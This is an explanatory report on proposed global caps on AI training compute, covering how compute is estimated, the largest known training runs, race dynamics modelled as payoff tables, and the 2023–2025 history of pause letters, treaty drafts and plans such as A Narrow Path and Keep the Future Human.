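# Global caps on AI training compute: proposals, enforcement and objections

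## What training compute is and what a cap on it would do

A global cap on AI training compute is a proposed legal limit on the amount of computation anyone in the world may use to train an AI model. No state has enacted one. Campaigners and researchers began drafting such limits in 2023. Most of them want to keep developers from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. They chose to limit computation because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, and because large amounts of it require many expensive chips, which very few firms can make.

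### Training runs, post-training and inference

A current AI model is a huge collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. In a training run, a cluster of chips feeds the model text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, compares the model's guess at each next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Each addition or multiplication in this process is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP performed to produce a model before anyone uses it. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip or cluster works. A training compute cap limits the total rather than the speed, so a slow cluster can still exceed it by running for long enough.

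Developers train models in stages. The first, pretraining, is a long pass over text. The next, post-training, makes the trained model more capable or changes its behaviour. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards success. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Claude's developer Anthropic, credits post-training with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. After training comes inference, which means running the finished model to get answers or actions from it.

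A cap on training compute does not limit inference. Whether it covers post-training depends on how the cap is drafted. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed treaty proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found that researchers disagreed on whether to count only pretraining or the later stages too.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

One estimate needs only the size of the model and the amount of text:

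training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a large public database of training runs, derives the factor of six on its methods page, *Estimation*. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find how much each parameter contributed to the error takes about four more. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. In models where each token passes through only part of the network, only the parameters in that part count.

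The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × useful FLOP/s per chip × seconds

Chips in a large cluster do useful work at only a fraction of their peak speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for memory and for each other. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in big runs at 30 to 50% of peak speed. Analysts usually measure stocks of chips in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. If an H100 delivers 10^15 useful FLOP/s, then 10,000 of them running for 100 days (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) perform 10^4 × 10^15 × (8.64 × 10^6), or about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

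That 10^15 is generous. It is roughly the chip's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so a developer gets it in practice only by using coarser 8-bit numbers and engineering the run well. Meta reported about 31 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, which works out at around a third of it. For thinking about a cap, though, a generous figure is sensible, since the worry is a violator who wrings the most out of each chip. The same speed is implicit in MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, where 16 H100s need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.)

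Outsiders often have neither set of inputs, so Epoch AI grades its estimates by how accurate it expects them to be. It expects its best estimates to be right within a factor of 3 and its speculative ones within a factor of about 30. Its estimate for GPT-4 was classed as speculative when it had to rely on second-hand reports of the hardware. The developer knows these inputs because it chooses the parameters, the tokens and the cluster before the run begins.

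### How large the biggest runs are

The frontier means the most capable models at a given time and the developers who make them. The estimates below come from Epoch AI, except the one for Grok 4, which Epoch lists separately as the largest known training run. The last column applies the 10^15 assumption to a cluster of 100,000 H100s.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
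| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.4 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.4 days |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, 2025) | 6.4 × 10^25 | 7.4 days |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025) | 1.5 × 10^26, speculative | 17 days |
| Grok-3 (xAI, 2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 53 days |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | about 5 × 10^26 | 58 days |

Chips are no longer the obstacle to runs of this size. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, enough to repeat the Grok 4 run in a little over eight days. It also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, a cap set at ten times the compute of the largest run would start to limit developers in about 17 months.

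Less is known about training compute in late 2026, because the leading developers usually keep these numbers secret. On 4 December, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them much less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread on the announcement, that the figure includes post-training. A few days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

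Both claims can be right, because "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that Anthropic's biggest models did go over. Each man also had a reason to prefer his number. Sacks was attacking a proposed regulatory threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which looks low beside 10^27, while Anthropic favours that threshold. McCandlish was at least describing his own company's training runs. The safest reading is that frontier models now range from somewhat under 10^26 FLOP to perhaps 10^27, and that a model's place in that range is a poor guide to its quality.

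### Why limit compute and not something else

A rule aimed at dangerous AI would ideally limit dangerous abilities, but MIRI argues that nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists, and by then a sufficiently dangerous model may be impossible to contain. Training compute can be calculated by a developer and checked by a regulator before training starts. A compute cap is also hard to exceed by accident, unlike a limit on abilities.

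Training compute is a rough proxy for a model's ability. Epoch AI estimated models' training compute from their scores on standard tests alone, then compared the estimates with the known figures. They were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is fairly close given that training runs differ by factors of hundreds. But Epoch AI had deliberately left out models trained with less efficient methods. The relationship is also weaker across generations, because better methods and data (algorithmic progress) let developers reach the same capability with less compute. More post-training weakens it further. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, counting the final run but not the experiments that led up to it.

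Compute is physical, unlike other ingredients of AI such as ideas and data, which can be copied for free. Chips occupy buildings, draw power and cost money. MIRI puts the cost of a 10^24 FLOP training run at around a million dollars, so a 10^26 FLOP run would cost about a hundred million at the same rate.

They also come out of a very narrow supply chain, which Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how AI agreements might be enforced, describe stage by stage:

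- **Lithography.** Printing the finest circuits onto silicon takes machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker.
- **Fabrication and packaging.** TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to make almost all of the world's advanced logic chips, the part that does the arithmetic. It also dominates the advanced packaging that joins them to their memory.
- **Memory.** AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to keep them supplied with data. Three firms make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

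A government that wanted to count every new AI chip, or to stop production, would have to deal with only a handful of companies. There are also few major buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chips that have already been sold and whose location is unknown would be harder for an enforcer to deal with.

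### Reporting, licensing and prohibition

Laws and treaty drafts alike speak of compute "thresholds", and the word covers rules with very different force.

| Rule | What a developer must do above the line | Can the run go ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Tell the authorities, and often assess and manage risks | Yes, by right |
| Licence | Get approval first, and accept inspection | Only if a regulator agrees |
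| Prohibition | Stay below the line | No |

A training compute cap prohibits training above a set amount of compute, called the strict threshold. Many drafts pair it with a lower, regulated threshold, above which a developer needs a licence, approval or monitoring. Scholefield and colleagues describe a draft by the researcher Tolga Bilge that has both thresholds. Only a joint international laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could develop models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues themselves recommend only a regulated threshold, with strict oversight above it and a network of national AI safety institutes that could pause development whose risks are unacceptable.

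The thresholds governments have adopted are much milder. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it banned nothing. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI places above that threshold, came out the next month.

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Developers can contest the presumption. These duties have applied since August 2025, and Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the threshold by then.

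In the United States, the 10^26 figure is still used in California's SB 53, a transparency law. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) expect its implementation to matter well outside the state. Anthropic backed the law, but since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25, IT之家 reports.

A compute threshold can therefore either trigger regulatory requirements or prohibit a training run. A developer that repeated the GPT-4 run today, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, would have to meet European documentation and testing requirements. A cap at 10^25 FLOP would make the same run illegal.

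### The race argument as a payoff table

Developers who say they fear advanced AI keep building it. The usual explanation is that a developer who stops alone hands the lead to someone less careful. States face the same competitive pressure, which Scholefield and colleagues give as one reason researchers prefer international agreements to national rules.

In a simplified example, two developers, A and B, can each stop at a given level of training compute or train past it. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters, except in the calculations of odds and penalties below.

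| | B stops | B trains on |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A trains on** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both developers prefer the outcome where both stop. But if A expects B to keep training, A gets 1 by training too and 0 by stopping, so A keeps training, and B reasons the same way. The table therefore has two stable outcomes, one where both stop and one where both keep training, and the second can last indefinitely even though neither developer wants it. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each developer would stop if it were confident enough that the other would. If A thinks B will stop with probability q, stopping is worth 3q to A and training is worth 2q + (1 − q), so A should stop only when q is above one half.

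More players make that harder. Suppose A has seven rivals, each 90% likely to stop, and the result is spoiled if even one keeps training. The chance that all seven stop is 0.9^7, or 48%, so A is better off racing.

A common cap on training compute can raise q, the probability a developer assigns to the others holding back. It sets one limit for everybody, so developers don't have to guess what the others mean by stopping. It also comes with verification, the methods parties use to check that the others are keeping to the agreement. Little punishment is needed in this version of the game, because a developer who is sure the others will comply doesn't want to defect.

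The incentives to race may be stronger than that. If the 2 is replaced with a 4, the best outcome for each developer is to keep training while the other stops. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which continuing to train has the higher payoff whatever the rival does, so trusting the rival to stop doesn't help. A cap then has to change the payoffs. With these numbers, the expected penalty for breaking it must exceed 1, so if inspectors catch half of all violations, the actual penalty must exceed 2. Weaker detection requires harsher penalties, and at some point no government would carry them out.

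Which table fits depends on what developers and governments want, and their public statements are weak evidence of that. Some statements hint at the milder game. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt "common limits" and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied for Anthropic, expressing interest and sharing data. The proposed measure was pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text, and the commitments would be voluntary. However, the companies can say this without giving up much, and they are still training models.

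Some developers would reject both tables. A developer that sees no great danger in racing will rank "both train on" above "both stop" and see a cap only as a loss imposed by others. The race argument can explain why people who already want to stop need a common rule to do so, but it gives nobody else a reason to want one.

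## 2023: from the pause letter to the first treaty draft with a compute cap

### A voluntary pause at GPT-4

The first widely read call to stop building ever larger AI models was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. Staff at the institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, wrote it after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that all the leading developers would join. If the laboratories could not arrange one quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

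OpenAI had recently written that the most advanced developers might at some point need to "agree to limit the rate of growth of compute" for new models. The institute replied that this point had come. But the institute was asking for more than OpenAI had described, because a limit on the rate of growth would still let each model use more compute than the last.

GPT-4, which OpenAI had released on 14 March, was an obvious place to draw the line. It was the strongest model on the market, so a pause at that level left existing products alone and affected only the few companies able to go further. But the letter did not define "more powerful". Nine days later, the institute wrote in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for the resulting model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above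 some threshold. This was the outline of a compute cap, although the institute offered it only as an example and gave no number. A number would have been hard to supply because OpenAI had kept GPT-4's training compute secret. A rival that wanted to comply could not have known whether its next run would exceed the limit.

The institute conceded that the regulators, audits and liability rules it wanted would take longer than six months to set up. It hoped that competing companies would use the pause to agree on safety protocols, and it believed that they would welcome a pause but felt too much competitive pressure to start one. This is the assurance game described in the previous section, with a public commitment by everyone as the proposed solution. The institute also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, which supports a six-month pause but not a longer one.

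The letter drew heavy press coverage and signatures from well-known researchers. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) announced one of them. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented on the first day. The institute that published the letter had to remove names that pranksters had added without their owners' knowledge.

None of the leading laboratories announced a pause. Google released its PaLM 2 model in May and said its next model, Gemini, was already in training. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own new AI company, xAI, in July. The six months ended in September, and no government had imposed a moratorium.

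### Yudkowsky's falling ceiling

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), his article in *Time* on 29 March, called on governments to shut down every large cluster of AI chips and every large training run, worldwide and indefinitely. It also called for a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, which would be lowered over the years as training methods became more efficient. Governments and militaries would get no exceptions.

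This has everything a global compute cap needs except a numerical limit. Its most original part was the falling ceiling. If better methods let developers reach the same capability with half the compute each year, then after three years a fixed ceiling would permit a model that would originally have taken eight times the permitted compute. Governments would have to cut the ceiling to an eighth to keep capability where it was.

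Yudkowsky's proposal is best remembered for its enforcement measures. He wanted governments to track every AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he thought other states should be willing to destroy it by airstrike. He also thought nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. He believes that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, which would make a war that leaves survivors the smaller loss. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at, say, one in a thousand would find the same policy reckless, so the dispute over airstrikes is mostly about that probability.

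The article came up at a White House press briefing within days. It also alarmed some readers who shared much of Yudkowsky's worry. One of them, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, read it as a call for governments to commit in advance to pre-emptive strikes, even against nuclear powers. Business Insider contrasted his demand with the six-month letter, which had become the moderate position.

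### PauseAI asks governments to impose the pause

Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded the campaign group PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. The group held its first protest outside Microsoft's office in Brussels. PauseAI's press release for the protest (2023) argued that a voluntary pause would fail because companies were unwilling to risk their competitive positions, so governments had to impose one. It said governments also had reasons not to go first, so they had to agree on the pause together at an international summit. Meindertsma repeated the demand in June, telling Euronews (2023) that one government should step forward, organise the summit and put a moratorium in place.

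That summer, Meindertsma proposed a way to define the moratorium in an article written with Otto Barten, director of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that informs the public about extinction risks. They proposed that governments prohibit the training of any model likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities, judged by the compute the run required and corrected over time for improvements in algorithmic efficiency. The United States and Britain, where the leading laboratories were, could act at once, and a treaty could follow at the AI safety summit that Britain was planning for the autumn. The proposal is close to Yudkowsky's falling ceiling, but it does not include airstrikes, and it would allow the ban to be lifted only once regulators were convinced that a model did not risk an uncontrolled takeover.

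PauseAI put figures on the line later. The table compares the article with PauseAI's proposal of October 2024 and its revision of February 2025.

| Version | What the pause covers | What puts a model over the line |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | Models likely to exceed GPT-4 | Training compute, corrected for better algorithms |
| October 2024 | Models "more powerful than GPT-4" | Over 10^12 parameters, or over 10^25 FLOP, or capabilities expected to exceed GPT-4's |
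| February 2025 | "The most powerful general AI systems" | Over 10^12 parameters, or over 10^25 FLOP, or an expected score above 86% on MMLU |

The October 2024 figures don't quite match their label, which refers to models more powerful than GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about twice the permitted compute, so GPT-4 itself would fall into that category. The February 2025 version no longer mentions GPT-4 but still shows its influence. GPT-4 had scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

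The exam score catches models that a compute limit misses. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese developer released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula in the previous section, a third of PauseAI's limit, and it has fewer than 10^12 parameters. It scored 88.5% on the exam. But a regulator would have to forecast the score before the run, and the developer would have a strong incentive to forecast a low one.

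In both versions, a model above the limit could go ahead if its safety could be guaranteed. PauseAI acknowledges that this may never be possible, so in practice the rule is a prohibition. Below the limit, the group wanted to require a licence for training runs above a certain size, and gave one billion parameters as an example. Parameter count is a poor substitute for a compute threshold because training compute also depends on the amount of data. Training a billion-parameter model takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP on 20 billion tokens and 9 × 10^22 FLOP on 15 trillion, 750 times as much.

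PauseAI also changed what it wanted from diplomacy. In October 2024 it wanted a treaty signed by every UN member state. Four months later it complained that three summits had produced nothing legally binding, and asked for a faster process that no single country could veto. Its March 2026 charter calls for a pause on the most powerful systems until binding international safety standards are in place, but gives no measure for deciding which systems those are. Its April 2026 proposal adds that, after a pause succeeds, a large enough coalition of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman AI even if it were safe, or object to the values and instructions its makers had given it.

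### The draft treaty, clause by clause

By November 2023, Andrea Miotti, of the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI, and the policy researcher Akash Wasil had drafted a treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023). The fourteen-article text draws on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and an earlier 2023 blueprint, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation. Researchers still cite Miotti and Wasil's draft, most recently in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

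Article II sets the cap. States would prohibit AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold", initially 10^24 FLOP, for both civilian and military purposes. This report classifies that as a strict threshold. Developers of systems between the "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP and the cap would have to show that they were following safeguards such as outside audits, information security and formal estimates of risk. The treaty would place no requirements on developers of systems below 10^21 FLOP.

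The prohibition covers development, deployment, possession and use, with no exception for existing models. Training GPT-4 took about 21 times the permitted compute, so a state that ratified the draft as written would have had to make OpenAI withdraw it. The pause letter, published only eight months earlier, had left GPT-4 in service. This is a big step, and Miotti and Wasil do not discuss it.

*Taking control* (2023), their policy paper for the British summit, gives the reasons for choosing 10^24, which it describes as roughly the size of ChatGPT. It cites an old extrapolation by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected computers to match the processing power of the human brain in the 2020s. It also cites GPT-4's exam results, including a score in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, and forecasts by people at leading laboratories that human-level AI could be only a few years off.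 The paper argues that better algorithms would make models more dangerous at any given level of compute, and that the vast majority of AI development needs far less than 10^24.

These are reasons to set a cap at or below the 2023 level, but not to choose 10^24 over 10^23 or 3 × 10^24. Miotti and Wasil call 10^24 only a starting point. They also evidently swapped "too low" and "too high" when describing the trade-off, since they warn that a threshold set "too low" would let others develop human-level AI and that one set "too high" would delay safe work.

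The two thresholds require very different amounts of hardware. Under the earlier, generous assumption about chip speed, a thousand H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in under 12 days, and a single H100 would reach 10^21 in the same time. By MIRI's cost estimate, regulation would begin at training runs costing about a thousand dollars. Most AI projects may still fall below that, since most models are small, but regulators would have to oversee a great many experiments that a university department could easily afford.

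Article I of Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers do most of the arithmetic in large training runs with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Read literally, the treaty would count almost none of that arithmetic. A redraft could fix this in one line by counting operations at any precision or by defining how to convert between precisions.

Article II would also have states prohibit human-level AI, superintelligence and "other forms of highly dangerous" systems, however little compute they used. On paper, this covers dangerous models trained below the cap. But the draft defines human-level AI as human-level performance at "a wide variety of intellectual tasks" and gives no test for deciding when a model qualifies. An inspector could hardly enforce the ban on it before a model existed.

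The thresholds could change under Article III, which would have the member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. The reason given is that the states recognise that dangerous systems will take less compute as methods improve. Miotti and Wasil say in their summary of the article that the thresholds will need to come down. But the article sets no schedule, formula or voting rule for changing them, so a single state that preferred the existing limit might be able to keep it by withholding consent.

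Enforcement would begin with each state reporting, under Article V, the amount and location of its "large concentrations" of advanced hardware, a term the draft does not define. The reports would have to be detailed enough for other states to check declared sites and detect secret ones. States would also negotiate a protocol for independent inspectors. Under Article II, they would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, could veto a response. For the technical side, *Taking control* relies on earlier work by others, including Yonadav Shavit's scheme for monitoring chips.

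The draft leaves the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations, which Article VI commits states to conduct in good faith. This single agency would verify compliance, adjust both thresholds and research how to control very powerful systems. It could lift the cap if it found compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The draft does not specify who would oversee the agency or how its members would vote.

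The emergency plans in Article IV are more concrete. Each state would have to show that it could detect and halt a training run before or immediately after it crossed the cap, and that it could cut off access to a dangerous model already in service. It would test these abilities regularly. *Taking control* describes such a drill, in which officials contact OpenAI and have ChatGPT withdrawn for a few minutes. A government could run such a drill within its own borders without a treaty, and it would learn how long a shutdown takes.

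Article VII is a single sentence that would commit states to cooperate in good faith on measures to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally. There is no fund and no right of access to models, so a country without an AI industry would gain little by signing.

The remaining articles provide for a hotline between leaders, protection for whistleblowers and talks to prevent an arms race, and they let states regulate more strictly. The treaty would take effect 60 days after the second ratification, so any two countries could bring it into force, though only for themselves. A member could leave on six months' notice by declaring that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. This wording comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice.

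The draft contains no penalty for breaking the cap. That might be tolerable in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma the treaty would fail. *Taking control* includes sanctions and a refusal to sell advanced chips to countries that stay out, but Miotti and Wasil did not carry these measures into the draft.

### MAGIC, the one laboratory above the cap

*Taking control*, the policy paper, also differs from the treaty in letting one body, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), train models above the cap. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is another name for human-level AI.) Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) had described MAGIC that October, in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, as the world's only advanced AI laboratory, run jointly by its member states. They, too, suggested a limit of 10^24 FLOP for everyone else.

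Cloud companies would do much of the enforcement. Almost all AI developers rent computing power from them, and Hausenloy and colleagues argue that the providers already track the size of training runs for ordinary business reasons. Member states would order them to block runs above the threshold and would check that other members did the same. Later, member states would also keep a register of each chip's location and impose export controls on countries that refused to take part.

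Inside MAGIC, researchers would start with models at about GPT-4's level and look for designs whose limits they could prove. If they succeeded, they would slowly move to more capable models, but they would stop if they could not show that a system was safe. The site would have no internet connection, and staff who leaked secrets could go to prison. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a location because it is stable and has good relations with both the United States and China. Members would share the results, beginning with narrow scientific systems such as those that predict protein structures. Sharing them gives small states more reason to join than the treaty's sentence on benefits does. Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly set aside whether any of this is politically feasible.

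When Wasil posted the treaty draft on AI risk forums, one commenter was glad that it left out MAGIC. He argued for a cap on the grounds that nobody, including an international laboratory, OpenAI or the US military, knows how to build human-level AI safely. If the cap is low enough to exceed harmlessly, he wrote, countries will want to exceed it for important projects of their own, and if it is high enough that exceeding it might be dangerous, the danger applies to MAGIC too. He also thought that people could accept a rule with no exceptions, but would resist one that let a supposedly more responsible group build what they could not.

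The objection is right that international control does not make a model safe, but it is less convincing as a case against the exemption. A sensible cap sits some way below the level where danger is likely, since nobody knows exactly where that level is. One laboratory without competitors could move through that gap slowly and stop when something looked wrong, which a dozen companies racing each other could not do. MAGIC therefore offers a lower risk above the cap, but whether that is enough depends on how wide the gap is and whether its managers would really stop.

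Hausenloy and colleagues themselves raise a problem that may be worse. MAGIC's researchers might find ways to get the same capability from smaller models. If those methods leaked, developers elsewhere could use them to make their largest models far more capable. MAGIC would then have weakened the cap meant to protect it, so Hausenloy and colleagues want its research vetted before it is shared, even with member states.

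The treaty leaves out MAGIC, but Article VI still gives the future agency the job of researching highly powerful AI, and makes the end of the cap depend on evidence that the agency can build superintelligence safely. Without an exemption from the cap, the agency would have to gather that evidence from theory and from models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP. If that proved impossible, the members would again have to choose between a permanent cap and an exemption.

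### A summit without a cap

That autumn, a third group of campaigners made similar proposals in an open letter calling for an international AI treaty. They wanted global thresholds on the compute used to train any one model, with a procedure for lowering them as algorithms improved. They also asked for a joint safety laboratory modelled on CERN (the European particle physics centre), a commission to monitor compliance, and shared access to safe models to give countries less reason to race. They proposed no figure for the thresholds. One forum reader asked whether "threshold" meant a maximum that nobody could exceed, and another replied that he read it that way.

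Within eight months, the proposals had moved from a voluntary six-month pause by a few companies to a permanent limit in international law, with annual revision and inspectors. By then, critics were also arguing that strict rules would benefit the largest AI companies. Miotti and Wasil proposed that one major country adopt a national cap, that a second summit consider the treaty six months after the British one, and that most of the major AI powers sign within a year. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute had sketched a similar timetable in the first version of an essay that autumn. The British summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, ended with a declaration of shared concern, and no country adopted a national cap.

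## 2024 to mid-2025: A Narrow Path, Keep the Future Human and the Compute Pause Button

The treaty draft of November 2023 set a numerical cap but no penalties, and left the enforcement agency to later talks. Three later plans gave much more detail on who would enforce a cap and with what powers. ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024 and revised it in April 2025. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, published *Keep the Future Human*, an expansion of his 2023 essay, in February 2025. In June 2025, eight researchers, including Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI, proposed a "Compute Pause Button".

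ControlAI and Aguirre would both let developers use up to 10^27 FLOP. That is a thousand times the limit in the 2023 draft, even though Andrea Miotti worked on both that draft and *A Narrow Path*. The higher limit would have allowed every model known in early 2025, including GPT-4, which the 2023 limit would have outlawed.

### Twenty years without superintelligence

*A Narrow Path* has three phases. In Phase 0, Safety, governments stop anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. In Phase 1, Stability, they build an international system that can survive competition between countries and companies. In Phase 2, Flourishing, they develop what ControlAI calls transformative AI, which could remake the economy but would remain a tool under human control.

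Miotti, who directs ControlAI, explained the 20-year figure in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He expected superintelligence within roughly 3 to 15 years if nothing changed. He called the figure a "forcing function" because, with a date attached, ControlAI had to ask whether each policy would hold that long. He also thought it would take many years for governments to build institutions and for scientists to learn to predict a model's capabilities before anyone trains it. The 20 years are therefore mainly a test for the policies, and the argument for the ban would be just as strong in year 21 if the science took 30 years.

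Phase 1 includes a joint international laboratory called GUARD. In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre (2025) describes ControlAI's plan as sending all frontier development through a single international body. He would support that plan too, but thinks it needs more political will than his own. GUARD resembles MAGIC, the laboratory Miotti helped propose in 2023, and faces the same objection, that joint ownership does not make a model safe.

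Phase 0 rests on prohibitions that apply to models of any size. Nobody may build superintelligence or a system that can break out of its environment. Developers also may not build "unbounded" systems, meaning those for which they cannot make a robust case that dangerous capabilities stay within known limits. The last prohibition, on AIs that improve other AIs, is the most contentious. ControlAI narrowed it to "found systems", which are programs found by a mathematical optimisation process rather than written by a person. One early critic pointed out that training is such a process, so the definition covers ChatGPT and nearly every other useful model.

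That objection has become stronger since 2024. In a later ControlAI essay, *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour write that people now use AI for a majority of software development tasks. A literal ban would therefore cover everyday engineering at every AI company. ControlAI could answer that runaway self-improvement would begin in this everyday work, but an inspector would still have to tell a forbidden improvement from an ordinary bug fix.

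Compute limits back up these prohibitions, but Miotti did not want policy to rely on them alone. He pointed to OpenAI's o1, which had improved by using more compute during inference, and training thresholds do not cover that compute.

### What the licences and speed limits apply to

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for American lawmakers, proposes three licences. Developers would need a training licence for any run above 10^25 FLOP, and would have to submit a plan for managing the risks and shutting the system down. Cloud providers and data centres operating above 10^17 FLOP/s would need a compute licence, which would require them to track their hardware and identify their customers. Anyone building on a licensed model would need an application licence, which would require them to declare the product's purpose and seek fresh approval if they made the model notably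 more capable. This last licence would cover post-training that uses too little compute to reach the training threshold.

*A Narrow Path* would let national regulators stop a training run or a whole project, permanently revoke a licence, remove teams and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases, they could dissolve a company and auction its assets. ControlAI wants these regulators to be independent of politicians, which one critic of the plan thinks is unrealistic in China.

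The limits in the three plans look alike on paper. Koopmanschap and Barten list them as follows.

| Plan | Training prohibited above | Training regulated above | Speed prohibited above | Speed regulated above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Narrow Path | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |
| Compute Pause Button | 10^25 FLOP | none | none | none |

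But the speeds measure different things. ControlAI's 10^17 is the capacity of a data centre, whatever its chips are doing. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, that is only 100 chips, which would fit in a 12-metre container. The 10^19 ceiling presumably measures capacity as well. If so, it is severe, because it equals the capacity of 10,000 H100s, and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle has about 70 times that.

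Aguirre's 10^20 limit applies to how fast one AI system runs. He also has large data centres in mind, but an owner could keep one open by dividing its chips among unconnected systems. His 10^18 threshold is the speed at which an operator must start reporting on a running model. In his example of how the plan would begin, it is also the size at which a cluster of connected chips comes under remote control.

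Under Aguirre's proposal, a developer who passes 10^25 FLOP in training must register the run and report its compute, and whether the developer needs approval depends on what the model can do. Koopmanschap and Barten classify his lower thresholds as a licensing regime, which overstates the requirements for training.

### Counting everything behind an output

Aguirre (2024) had already called for an indefinite limit on training compute and a limit on how fast a model may run in *Close the Gates*, a September 2024 version of *Keep the Future Human*. He wrote that about 10^25 FLOP, roughly GPT-4's level, might mark the boundary between human-competitive and superhuman AI. Five months later he proposed a starting cap of 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times higher, and noted that no existing model had used that much.

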